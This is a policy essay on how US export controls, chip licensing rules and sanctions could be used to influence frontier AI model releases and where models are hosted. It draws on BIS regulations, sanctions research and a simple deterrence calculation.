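# Export controls and trade sanctions as levers on frontier AI releases and on where AI is hosted

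## Export controls, sanctions and the parts of an AI system they can reach

An export control requires a government licence before software, technical knowledge or a listed item goes to a foreign country or person. An economic sanction restricts trade, finance or property to punish a country, firm or person or to change their conduct. Governments have long used both against weapons programmes and hostile states. In October 2022 the United States put broad export controls on the chips used to train advanced AI, and in June 2026 it applied them to the use of AI models.

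Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer decides whether to release such a model, when, to whom and with what safeguards, and a reckless decision can put dangerous abilities within anyone's reach. A government that can withhold chips, customers or markets may be able to penalize reckless releases, and may also gain some say over where the chips that run a model are located. How much power it has depends on the legal tools, and most of the relevant ones are American.

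### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some goods that foreigners make with American parts, software or know-how. Coverage alone does not mean an item needs a licence, and most covered goods leave the country without one. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

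The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips that meet certain performance thresholds fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Servers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Goods that are subject to the export regulations but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

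BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group D:5, in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo and matters most for AI because it includes China. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, lists about two dozen members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules generally list Macau alongside Group D:5.

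Export controls can depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chip is going. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that, before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to roughly 40 countries, and to supply a company anywhere if it or its parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. An exporter could therefore ship a chip to a carmaker in Munich without a licence, but needed one to ship the same chip to a Chinese firm's subsidiary there.

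The Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence, and an entry can cover any item under the EAR, including ordinary office equipment. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials can add a party only if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The same section forbids BIS to list a US person, so BIS could list a foreign AI developer but not an American one.

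Some licence requirements depend on how an item will be used. BIS restricts exports for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries, and for certain supercomputers and chipmaking. The military-intelligence rule can apply to any item under the EAR, including unlisted goods.

When an export requires a licence, BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban. According to Katten, that presumption applies to direct sales of advanced AI chips to companies in D:5 countries, except for some sales of weaker chips to China or Macau.

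BIS can impose a licence requirement by private letter as well as by published rule. In an "is informed" letter, it notifies one company that it needs a licence for stated items or recipients, with immediate effect. Officials may give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. Under a rule change by BIS (2008), a company that learns of such a requirement while its goods are in transit must stop and get a licence before completing the delivery. BIS sent these letters to chip companies shortly before the October 2022 rule. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a trade lawyer complained that a company may receive one while its competitor does not. The complaint is fair, but the letters' speed makes them relevant to AI releases, since an ordinary rule takes months to write and a developer can release a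 model in an afternoon.

BIS sends other private notices, such as "supplier list" and "red flag" letters. Recipients generally have to check a named foreign customer more closely, apply for a licence, or both, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024).

### Goods made abroad and knowledge shared at home

American export law can also cover goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS treats a foreign-made item as subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if an essential machine in the plant that made it is such a product. For example, a Taiwanese factory might make an AI chip for a European customer without any American company ordering, making or shipping it. If one of the factory's essential machines is a direct product of the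 specified US technology, the chip is subject to the EAR.

BIS has written several versions of the rule. The version for advanced AI chips applies whatever their destination. The version for certain chipmaking machines applies when they are going to Macau or a D:5 country, and a single chip inside the machine can be enough to trigger it. A separate test, called *de minimis*, covers foreign goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, ordinarily 25 per cent, or 10 per cent if they are going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

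A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled source code to an engineer from India who is in California on a work visa counts as an export to India. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a computer executes, is not a deemed export.

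### Sanctions and import bans

The Treasury Department's sanctions restrict property and dealings, whereas BIS controls the movement of goods and technology. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions, largely under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers once he has declared a national emergency. OFAC maintains comprehensive embargoes against Cuba and Iran and also targets individual firms and people. When it puts a firm on its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, Americans must freeze any of the firm's property they hold and stop doing business with it.

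BIS describes Treasury's list of blocked persons and its own Entity List as parallel tools for restricting economic activity, but Treasury's list restricts much more. A company on the Entity List may still hold a US bank account, sell to American customers and take American investment, unless another rule forbids it. A blocked company needs Treasury's permission to do any of these things.

Import and market bans work in the opposite direction from export controls, by keeping foreign products from domestic buyers. BIS has such powers outside the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 791.311 “Is-informed” notices*, part of the federal rules on internet-connected vehicles, it can send individual notices to importers of connectivity hardware and to vehicle makers. A comparable ban on a foreign AI model would threaten the developer's American sales but not its chip supply.

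### One model, from factory machines to open download

If an American company trains a frontier model, sells access to it for a while and then gives it away, a government could interfere at several points. At each point, the government would have to give orders to a different party and would have a different chance of reversing what had already happened.

The AI supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment, such as the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only a few companies make the most advanced machines, so officials have few firms to watch. These controls act slowly, because years can pass between blocking the sale of a machine and preventing someone from training a model. Machines already in foreign factories stay there, but the US government can make them less useful. BIS applies the same controls to a machine and to the software keys that activate or renew a customer's right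 to use it. If BIS later adds the customer to the Entity List, the supplier needs a licence for every further key.

BIS can impose duties on each company involved in making a chip. One company designs it, a second usually fabricates it and a third may package and test it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence, anywhere in the world, when a fabricator or packaging firm transfers certain advanced chips whose designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status. Resale after delivery, whether to a third country or to a new user in the same country, can require a fresh licence. If the holder of the chips ignores this duty, BIS can punish the holder and cut off later shipments, but it has no physical control over the chips already delivered, which will keep working.

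Once a data centre has installed the chips, regulators must direct their orders to its operator. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of chip performance, to or for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The rule also covers chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that later starts offering this service must get authorisation at that point, even if the original shipment was lawful. Rented computing power is easier to take back than sold hardware because the operator can close an account and keep the chips, though the customer still has any model it has already trained.

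The hosting jurisdiction, the state where the chips are located, can also inspect or close a data centre under its own law. US officials may carry out checks abroad, but BIS tells them to act consistently with the host country's laws to the extent possible. US leverage at this stage comes mostly from the operator's need for more American chips.

Training produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who holds them run the model without the developer. An order restricting the weights would naturally be directed at the developer and any cloud company that stores them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes ECCN 4E091, a control-list entry created in January 2025 that covered the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing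 the entry, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry. Controls on end users and end uses remain, as do "is informed" letters, and none of these depends on a list entry for weights.

BIS does not treat sending software or technology abroad as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. Giving someone the decryption key can count as an export. If weights qualify as technology, which is how the 2025 entry classified them, a developer could keep an encrypted copy on a foreign server without exporting anything. But if an unauthorized person obtains an unencrypted copy, they can easily duplicate it, and an order to the developer will not recover it.

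With paid access, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send requests over a network and receive answers. One company can shut off all access within hours, which makes this the easiest stage to reverse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts how an "is informed" letter led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for every user worldwide in June 2026. Lawyers dispute whether such access is an export at all. Customers keep the answers they already have, including any working attack software the model wrote for them. A rival may also have used the model's outputs to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

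The last stage in this example is open download, where both the law and the technology make a model hard to control once the developer has released it. Under Part 734, unclassified software or technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction counts as "published" and falls outside the EAR. Posting it on a public website is enough. Officials could still press the site to take the file down, but they have no practical way to find every private copy. An order to a single company can therefore contain the model only before the upload, and even then a regulation that exempts published material is an awkward basis for the order. However, BIS has already excluded some files from the exemption. Computer files that are ready to drive a machine tool to produce a firearm stay under control even after someone posts them online.

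### Denying a capability and changing a release

Governments use these tools for two purposes, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The first is to deny a rival some capability. The November 2026 rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, aims to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". Such a rule works if those actors end up with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, even if it doesn't persuade them of anything.

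The second purpose is to change a release decision by getting a developer to wait, add safeguards or begin with a smaller group of users. A restriction succeeds at this if it changes what the developer does, regardless of how many chips a rival owns.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows how easily denying models to foreign adversaries can overlap with controlling their release in general. One of its legal grounds was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, but in practice it affected how an American company offered its products to everyone, including Americans. Mayer Brown reports that a second letter, on 26 June, let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The result looked much like a staged release designed by the government.

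Slowing a developer and influencing what it releases are separate purposes, and evidence that a restriction serves one is not evidence that it serves the other. A chip control might set a Chinese developer back by a year without making it less willing to post its next model for anyone to download. It might even reduce the US government's leverage, since a developer that has already lost access to American chips has less to fear from a threat to withhold them.

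## How an economic penalty could change a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model weighs what it expects to earn against what it might lose. A government can add to the possible losses by threatening to cut off the developer's chips, customers or bank accounts. If the added losses are large enough, the developer should choose to wait or to release the model more carefully. This argument rests on several premises, some much easier to accept than others.

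An economic penalty can deter a release only if the developer expects to gain from it, as frontier labs plainly do. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an industry in which most labs carry more debt relative to income than almost any other business would tolerate, and keep releasing slightly better models because any rival might overtake them. For a lab in that position, each month of delay means lost income and more time for rivals to get ahead.

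Other people also bear most of the harm a model causes. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, while the developer may face a lawsuit and bad publicity. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused would already have reason enough to be careful.

An economic penalty can change a release decision only if the government can threaten something the developer values. American officials have a lot of leverage over a lab that buys American chips and sells to American companies, but very little over one that trains on hardware from its own country and serves users there.

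For the threat to work, the developer must also believe that officials would notice a breach, that the law allows the penalty and that the government would accept the cost to its own economy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The Trump administration has relaxed controls on some advanced chips since dropping its predecessor's main AI chip rule, while Congress has worked on tightening them. A developer could reasonably guess that officials would bargain away a penalty a year after imposing it.

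Finally, the penalty must depend on the release. A Chinese lab that expects to lose American chips whatever it does has no reason to hold back a model, and neither does a lab that expects its penalty to disappear in the next tariff deal. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) defines economic coercion as disrupting trade, or threatening to, unless the target gives in to "an articulated political demand". For an AI developer, the demand might be to complete certain tests before publishing a model's weights. A developer that hasn't been told what the government wants cannot know how to avoid the penalty.

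### How large the penalty must be

A threat should deter a developer that cares only about money when

p × F > G − L

Here p is the developer's estimate of the probability that the government will impose the penalty, and F is what the penalty would cost the developer. G is the developer's gain from the release. L is the loss it expects from the release with or without the penalty, through things such as lawsuits and departing customers.

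Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would earn a lab $500m and that the lab's own expected loss is $100m. Without a penalty, the lab expects to gain $400m. If it puts the chance of a penalty at 0.4, the penalty has to exceed $1bn to make the release a net loss, because 0.4 × $1bn is $400m. The table below changes one term at a time.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
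| None | $400m ÷ 0.4 | Penalty must exceed $1bn |
| Lab's own expected loss is $300m | $200m ÷ 0.4 | Penalty must exceed $500m |
| Chance of a penalty is 0.1 | $400m ÷ 0.1 | Penalty must exceed $4bn |
| Government can reach only $150m | 0.4 × $150m = $60m | No deterrence |
| Lab would lose $3bn without imported chips | $400m ÷ $3bn | Deterrence if the chance exceeds about 0.13 |
| Home state repays three quarters of the penalty | $1bn ÷ 0.25 | Penalty must exceed $4bn |

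The lab with only $150m within reach would go ahead even if punishment were certain, since it would still be $250m better off. Even a large company could be in this position if it kept nearly all its chips, staff and customers where the threatening government has no power over them.

The lab that depends on imported chips is much easier to deter, because even a modest chance of losing its supply outweighs the profit from one model. But it can reduce the $3bn it stands to lose by stockpiling chips and finding domestic suppliers.

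If a lab is state-backed, its home government can compensate it for the penalty, or reward it for a release that brings the country prestige. States have compensated each other for economic pressure before. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) describes how the United States and its allies aided Yugoslavia when Stalin put pressure on it, and how the Soviet Union later helped Ethiopia against American sanctions. In both cases the aid was worth more than the damage from the pressure.

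The condition also shows why a penalty tied to nationality deters so little. Strictly, p should be the amount by which the release raises the probability of a penalty. If a lab thinks it has a 0.3 chance of losing its chips even if it behaves well, and a 0.4 chance if it releases recklessly, p is only 0.1. The penalty would then have to exceed $4bn instead of $1bn to deter the release.

A developer usually has choices other than releasing recklessly or not releasing at all. Suppose the lab in the example could earn $350m, with no penalty and no losses of its own, by testing the model for longer and starting with a small group of customers. The reckless release would then be worth only $50m more than the careful one, and a penalty of just over $125m would be enough to deter it. Even the lab with $150m within reach of a penalty would choose the careful release. The same threat is therefore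 much more effective if the government leaves the developer a profitable way to comply.

These calculations include only financial motives. Some founders also want to be first, or believe that everyone should have the model weights, so changing their decision would take a larger penalty than their company's finances suggest.

### Denial, punishment and conditional access

A government can use control over access to the same chips or customers in three ways. Denial removes the means to train or run a model. Punishment imposes an economic penalty after the developer has acted. Conditional access gives the developer something valuable while it meets certain conditions.

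| | Speed | Evidence needed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Years for chipmaking machines, hours or days for hosted models | A forecast that the recipient or the model is dangerous | Officials can restore supply but not lost time |
| Punishment | The threat can work at once, but the penalty comes after the release | Proof of who released what and which rule they broke | Officials can lift the penalty, but nobody can recall copied weights |
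| Conditional access | Fast while a supplier controls the service | Regular checks that the developer meets the conditions | A supplier can suspend and restore a service, but sold chips keep working |

Denial doesn't require the government to prove that anyone has done wrong, so it is useful in an emergency but also blunt. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the June 2026 order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Denial also works on a developer that would ignore any threat. But it rewards caution only if officials are willing to restore what they withheld.

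Conditional access rewards caution, and the incentive lasts from one model to the next because the developer always has access to lose. It also requires continuous work from the government. Someone has to inspect the tests and safeguards, and the supplier has to keep enough control to cut the developer off.

Punishment takes the least preparation, since a government can announce a threat without inspecting anyone. Its weakness is timing, especially with open-weight models, which anyone may download. A threat can change the developer's decision only before the upload. Afterwards, the government can still cut off the developer's chips, which may delay its next model and deter other developers, but it cannot undo the release.

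The threat of a penalty after release also has a credibility problem. Once the weights are public, imposing the penalty loses the government trade and diplomatic goodwill and does nothing to contain the model. A developer that foresees this may conclude that officials will not follow through. Officials can make the threat more credible by writing the penalty into law beforehand, so that imposing it does not depend on whether they still think it worthwhile after the release.

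The evidence may also arrive late. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. British and American government testers published their joint assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. A government that waited for that report before threatening Moonshot with a penalty would have had four days to influence the company's decision.

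### What sanctions researchers count as success

Governments have threatened AI developers too rarely for anyone to calculate a success rate. The closest large body of evidence is about sanctions against countries. Researchers call the country applying pressure the "sender" and the country it wants to influence the "target".

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 cases from the First World War onward and judged that sanctions succeeded in about a third. In a 2014 essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Hufbauer reported a similar rate for 224 episodes and called his standards "tolerant". He counts sanctions as successful if they contributed substantially to achieving at least part of the sender's goal. He doesn't count them as successful merely because they hurt the target's economy or pleased voters at home.

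Sanctions have succeeded more often when the demand was modest. In Hufbauer's figures since 1970, they succeeded in 16 of 35 attempts to win modest policy changes and in 15 of 53 attempts to win major ones, such as stopping a military adventure or weakening an army. Asking a lab to spend two more months on testing would probably be a modest demand, while asking a company that has built its business on open models to stop publishing weights would be a major one.

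In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the Hufbauer study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the successes. He judged that force had settled 18 of the 40 and that six did not involve economic sanctions. In another eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession, and he considered the remaining three impossible to judge.

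Part of the disagreement is about definitions. For Pape, a sanction tries to change a government's political behaviour by making its country poorer. He excludes both disputes over the terms of trade and strategic embargoes, which withhold critical goods to prevent or delay an adversary's military progress. On that definition, most chip controls against China are not sanctions, so his count is not evidence of whether they deny China computing power. Baldwin, another political scientist, considered whether officials and scholars are talking about different things, which would explain why officials keep using sanctions that scholars dismiss. Pape quotes him as treating any loss that a target suffers for defiance as at least a partial success. That standard is too generous here, since a developer might accept the loss and publish the weights anyway.

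Pape's explanation of why sanctions fail applies only partly to companies. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's goals, that modern states find substitutes for what they lose, and that rulers push the costs onto the powerless. A company can look for substitutes too, but its investors are unlikely to accept years of losses out of patriotism. Pape also accepts that economic pressure can work in purely economic disputes, and releasing a model is often a business decision. His success rate of five in 115 cases therefore probably understates how likely a private lab would be to give in if it lost its chips. The rate may be a better guide to a lab whose government treats its models as a national achievement.

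*Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, puts the success rate of most targeted sanctions at about 20 per cent, against about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions. These figures measure changes in a country's behaviour, so they are an imperfect comparison for a threat against an AI developer. When a government sanctions an industry to influence a president, the industry has to suffer and the president has to care. A threat against an AI developer can work without the second step, because the company that would suffer also makes the decision.

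### Threats that never had to be carried out

Counting only imposed sanctions leaves out the threats that worked. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Nearly half of the cases were purely about trade, so the collection is closer to commercial decisions than Pape's.

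The success rate in these data depends heavily on how outcomes are counted. It is 27 per cent if success means the target gave in, partly or completely, and cases with unknown outcomes count as failures. It rises to 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and the unknown cases are left out. Of the 576 successes under this broader definition, 262 came before the sender had imposed any sanctions.

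For AI releases, those 262 cases matter most, because pressure can prevent the harm from an open-weight model only at the threat stage. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an article on American foreign aid, reports that targets are more likely to give in at this stage when the threatened sanctions are credible and costly. It cites *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013), which found that threats of severe costs were far more effective. That fits the deterrence condition, in which a higher p or F makes the developer more likely to hold back.

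Imposed sanctions often work too slowly to change a release decision. In Hufbauer's data, the successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average. Morgan and colleagues found that about half of their cases ended within a year, but a developer can release several models in that time.

Their data cannot show how well a general rule against reckless releases would work. The researchers left out standing threats, such as the permanent American warning to any state that might sponsor terrorism, unless a particular country broke the rule or received an explicit threat. Most countries were never going to sponsor terrorists, and counting them as successes would have made threats look far too effective. Anyone evaluating a law on AI releases would face the same difficulty. If a lab delays a model, an outsider can rarely tell whether it feared the penalty, found a fault or ran short of chips.

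### Why allies yield more than adversaries

Drezner opens his book with a severe economic penalty that failed and a milder one that worked. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost it about half its national income, and it still refused to leave. Soon afterwards, the United States held back $10bn in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building new settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused and lost the 1992 election, and the next government agreed to a freeze.

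Drezner explains the difference by how much future conflict each target expected with the sender. A country that expects many more conflicts fears that conceding will weaken it in them, both because it gives up something useful and because it looks easy to coerce. An ally expects fewer conflicts, so it can focus on the immediate harm from refusing. Senders also expect more conflicts with adversaries, which makes them more willing to threaten those countries. As a result, they make the most threats where they can expect the smallest concessions.

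Hufbauer's figures fit this pattern. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases when the two countries had previously been on cordial terms and in 18 per cent when they had been antagonistic. In one of his examples, which is unusually close to the AI problem, mild American pressure in the mid-1970s persuaded South Korea and Taiwan not to build nuclear reprocessing plants. Both governments were friendly to the United States, and they gave up a dangerous technology before they had built it, when giving it up was still possible.

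Drezner's theory concerns relations between states, but it can be applied to AI companies through their governments' alliances. A French or South Korean lab could agree to an American request for more testing without much fear that the US government would use the concession to ruin it. A Chinese lab would have to consider whether agreeing once would invite further demands, and how the Chinese government would react to a Chinese company taking instructions from the United States. American threats are therefore likely to work best on developers in allied countries, which the US government is least willing to threaten. The theory does not cover American labs, which the US government can regulate directly.

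### Control of the hubs

A state's power to threaten economic penalties depends partly on its position in the world economy. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because businesses save money by using the same bank, exchange or messaging service as everyone else. Many of these hubs are in the United States. "Weaponized interdependence" is when a state with authority over a hub uses it against other countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it more formally as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

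Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from a state's ability to close its own large market and from a supplier's hold over a single dependent customer. A hub lets a state interfere with dealings between foreigners, either by collecting information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or by cutting others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In the deterrence condition, the panopticon effect raises the probability of a penalty, since officials are more likely to find out what a developer is doing, and the chokepoint effect raises the penalty's size. A government can get both effects through a chip supplier or cloud company that knows who is training a large model and can refuse to serve them.

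The best evidence that such pressure can move companies comes from Iran. Eric Lorber, replying to Hufbauer in Cato Unbound, describes how the US Treasury made European and Asian firms choose between doing business in Iran and using American financial markets. The American market was worth more to them, and many left Iran while its government was still negotiating over its nuclear programme. A developer forced to choose between a reckless release and its chip supply would be in a similar position. But trade with Iran was ongoing, so a firm caught late could still stop, whereas a developer needs to publish its weights only once.

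Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub it owns as leverage only if its domestic laws and institutions let it give the hub orders. They contrast SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies could obtain information from SWIFT and exclude countries from it when they agreed. American officials could obtain information from internet companies but had no comparable power to make them cut a country off. The officials are in a similar position with an American website that hosts open weights, because export law exempts published software.

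The United States also needs other countries' help to restrict chip exports, because companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan are essential to the supply chain. Morgan and colleagues found that 51 per cent of multilateral sanctions succeeded, against 31 per cent of unilateral ones, counting as successes only cases in which the target gave in. Hufbauer warns that large coalitions often agree on weaker measures. The gain therefore probably comes from including the countries that could otherwise supply the missing goods, rather than from the number of countries taking part.

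Farrell and Newman expect hubs to resist change in the short to medium term. Chatham House doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint permanently, because developers are learning to do more with less computing power and smugglers are supplying some of what they still need. Open weights escape this kind of control more quickly, because a published model soon has many suppliers and needs no shared network. Farrell and Newman exclude such goods from their theory.

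## US and allied controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends mainly on its computing power, which BIS measures as total processing performance (TPP). ECCN 3A090, the control-list entry for AI chips, sets limits on TPP. BIS has rewritten the chip rules several times since October 2022, often after companies found a legal way to keep selling to China.

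### How BIS scores a chip

AI models run mostly on one simple step, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. BIS counts these steps:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

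Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the score is the same. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but BIS counts only "dense" ones.

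BIS also calculates performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19. ECCN 3A090 combines the two measures as follows.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
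| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, fall under these two categories only if their TPP is at least 4,800. BIS treats 3A090.b chips more leniently. When it created the category in 2023, it let exporters ship some of them after giving notice.

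### How the chip rules changed from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule used the same figure of 4,800, but a chip needed a licence only if its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, also reached 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so slow connections between the chips waste much of their computing power.

Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second, and later with the H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100. It could legally sell both to China. The slower connections made training less efficient, but engineers could partly make up for that by organising the work differently.

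BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route by replacing the interconnect speed criterion with one for performance density. A limit on TPP alone would have encouraged companies to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, well below the 4,800 threshold, but its performance density would still be about 6, enough to require a licence. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, BIS also extended the restrictions to Middle Eastern countries and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

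Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. If the TPP had reached 2,400 or the density 3.2, the chip would have fallen under 3A090.b. The H20 is much slower than an H100 at training, but it is good at running finished models to answer users' questions. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can do that work, and the H20 can move 4,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with the H100's 3,350.

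In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). This memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. The rule created a new category, 3A090.c, for memory that moved more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area, which covered all the high-bandwidth memory then in production. Its main targets were Chinese designers such as Huawei, which needed separate memory stacks, most of them from South Korea, for their own processors. The rule did not stop sales of the H20, because that chip's memory was already built in.

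Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places the memory rule in a series that BIS issued around the change of presidents. Another rule in the series, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), addressed the problem that a manufacturer may have only the customer's account of what a chip will do. BIS told manufacturers and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they could show otherwise, for example because BIS had approved its designer. BIS (2026) postponed an April 2026 deadline in this rule, and in November 2026 it narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

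BIS also claims authority over some Chinese-designed chips. In May 2025, when it abandoned the worldwide licensing system it had announced in January, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists prison among the possible penalties. The warning could deter a company in Malaysia or Germany that wants to keep buying American technology, but it is much less likely to deter a lab in China, where the government wants companies to use domestic chips.

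Because the limits were published, chip designers knew exactly what they could still sell and designed products to fit. Nvidia's A800 and H20 were legal, so BIS could not have stopped them with better enforcement. It had to change the limits or, as it later did with the H20, send Nvidia a letter requiring an export license.

### Machines for making chips

Controls on finished chips give China a reason to make its own, so the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment. The October 2022 rule counted a factory as advanced if it made logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16/14 nanometre generation or a more advanced one, DRAM memory with features of 18 nanometres or less, or NAND memory with 128 or more layers. A supplier that knew a Chinese factory made such chips needed a licence to send it anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations for that work. Americans also needed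 a licence to help the factory use foreign machines.

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the list of controlled machines. The December 2024 rule added about two dozen more types and extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made machines. BIS added 140 entries to the Entity List at the same time.

Some chip factories in China belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies. The Biden administration let a few foreign owners bring in most American equipment without individual licences. BIS ended this arrangement in August 2025, according to its *News and Updates*, and gave the companies 120 days to obtain licences. BIS said it would grant licences for running existing factories but not for expanding or upgrading them. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix later received annual approvals, which let the US government reconsider each year.

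The US has been slow to enforce its equipment rules. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay a penalty of about $252m for shipping machines to a Chinese company on the Entity List in 2021 and 2022. It had sent them to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. The shipments were worth about $126m, and the law capped the penalty at twice that amount.

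### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The H20 was below every limit in 3A090, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5bn. The administration reversed itself after three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. The government gained very little from Nvidia, because the company sold only about $50m worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, after Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

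On 8 December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. The government would take 25 per cent, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application, so the administration used an import tariff instead. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that eligible H200s faced a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so they would not ordinarily need to pass through the United States.

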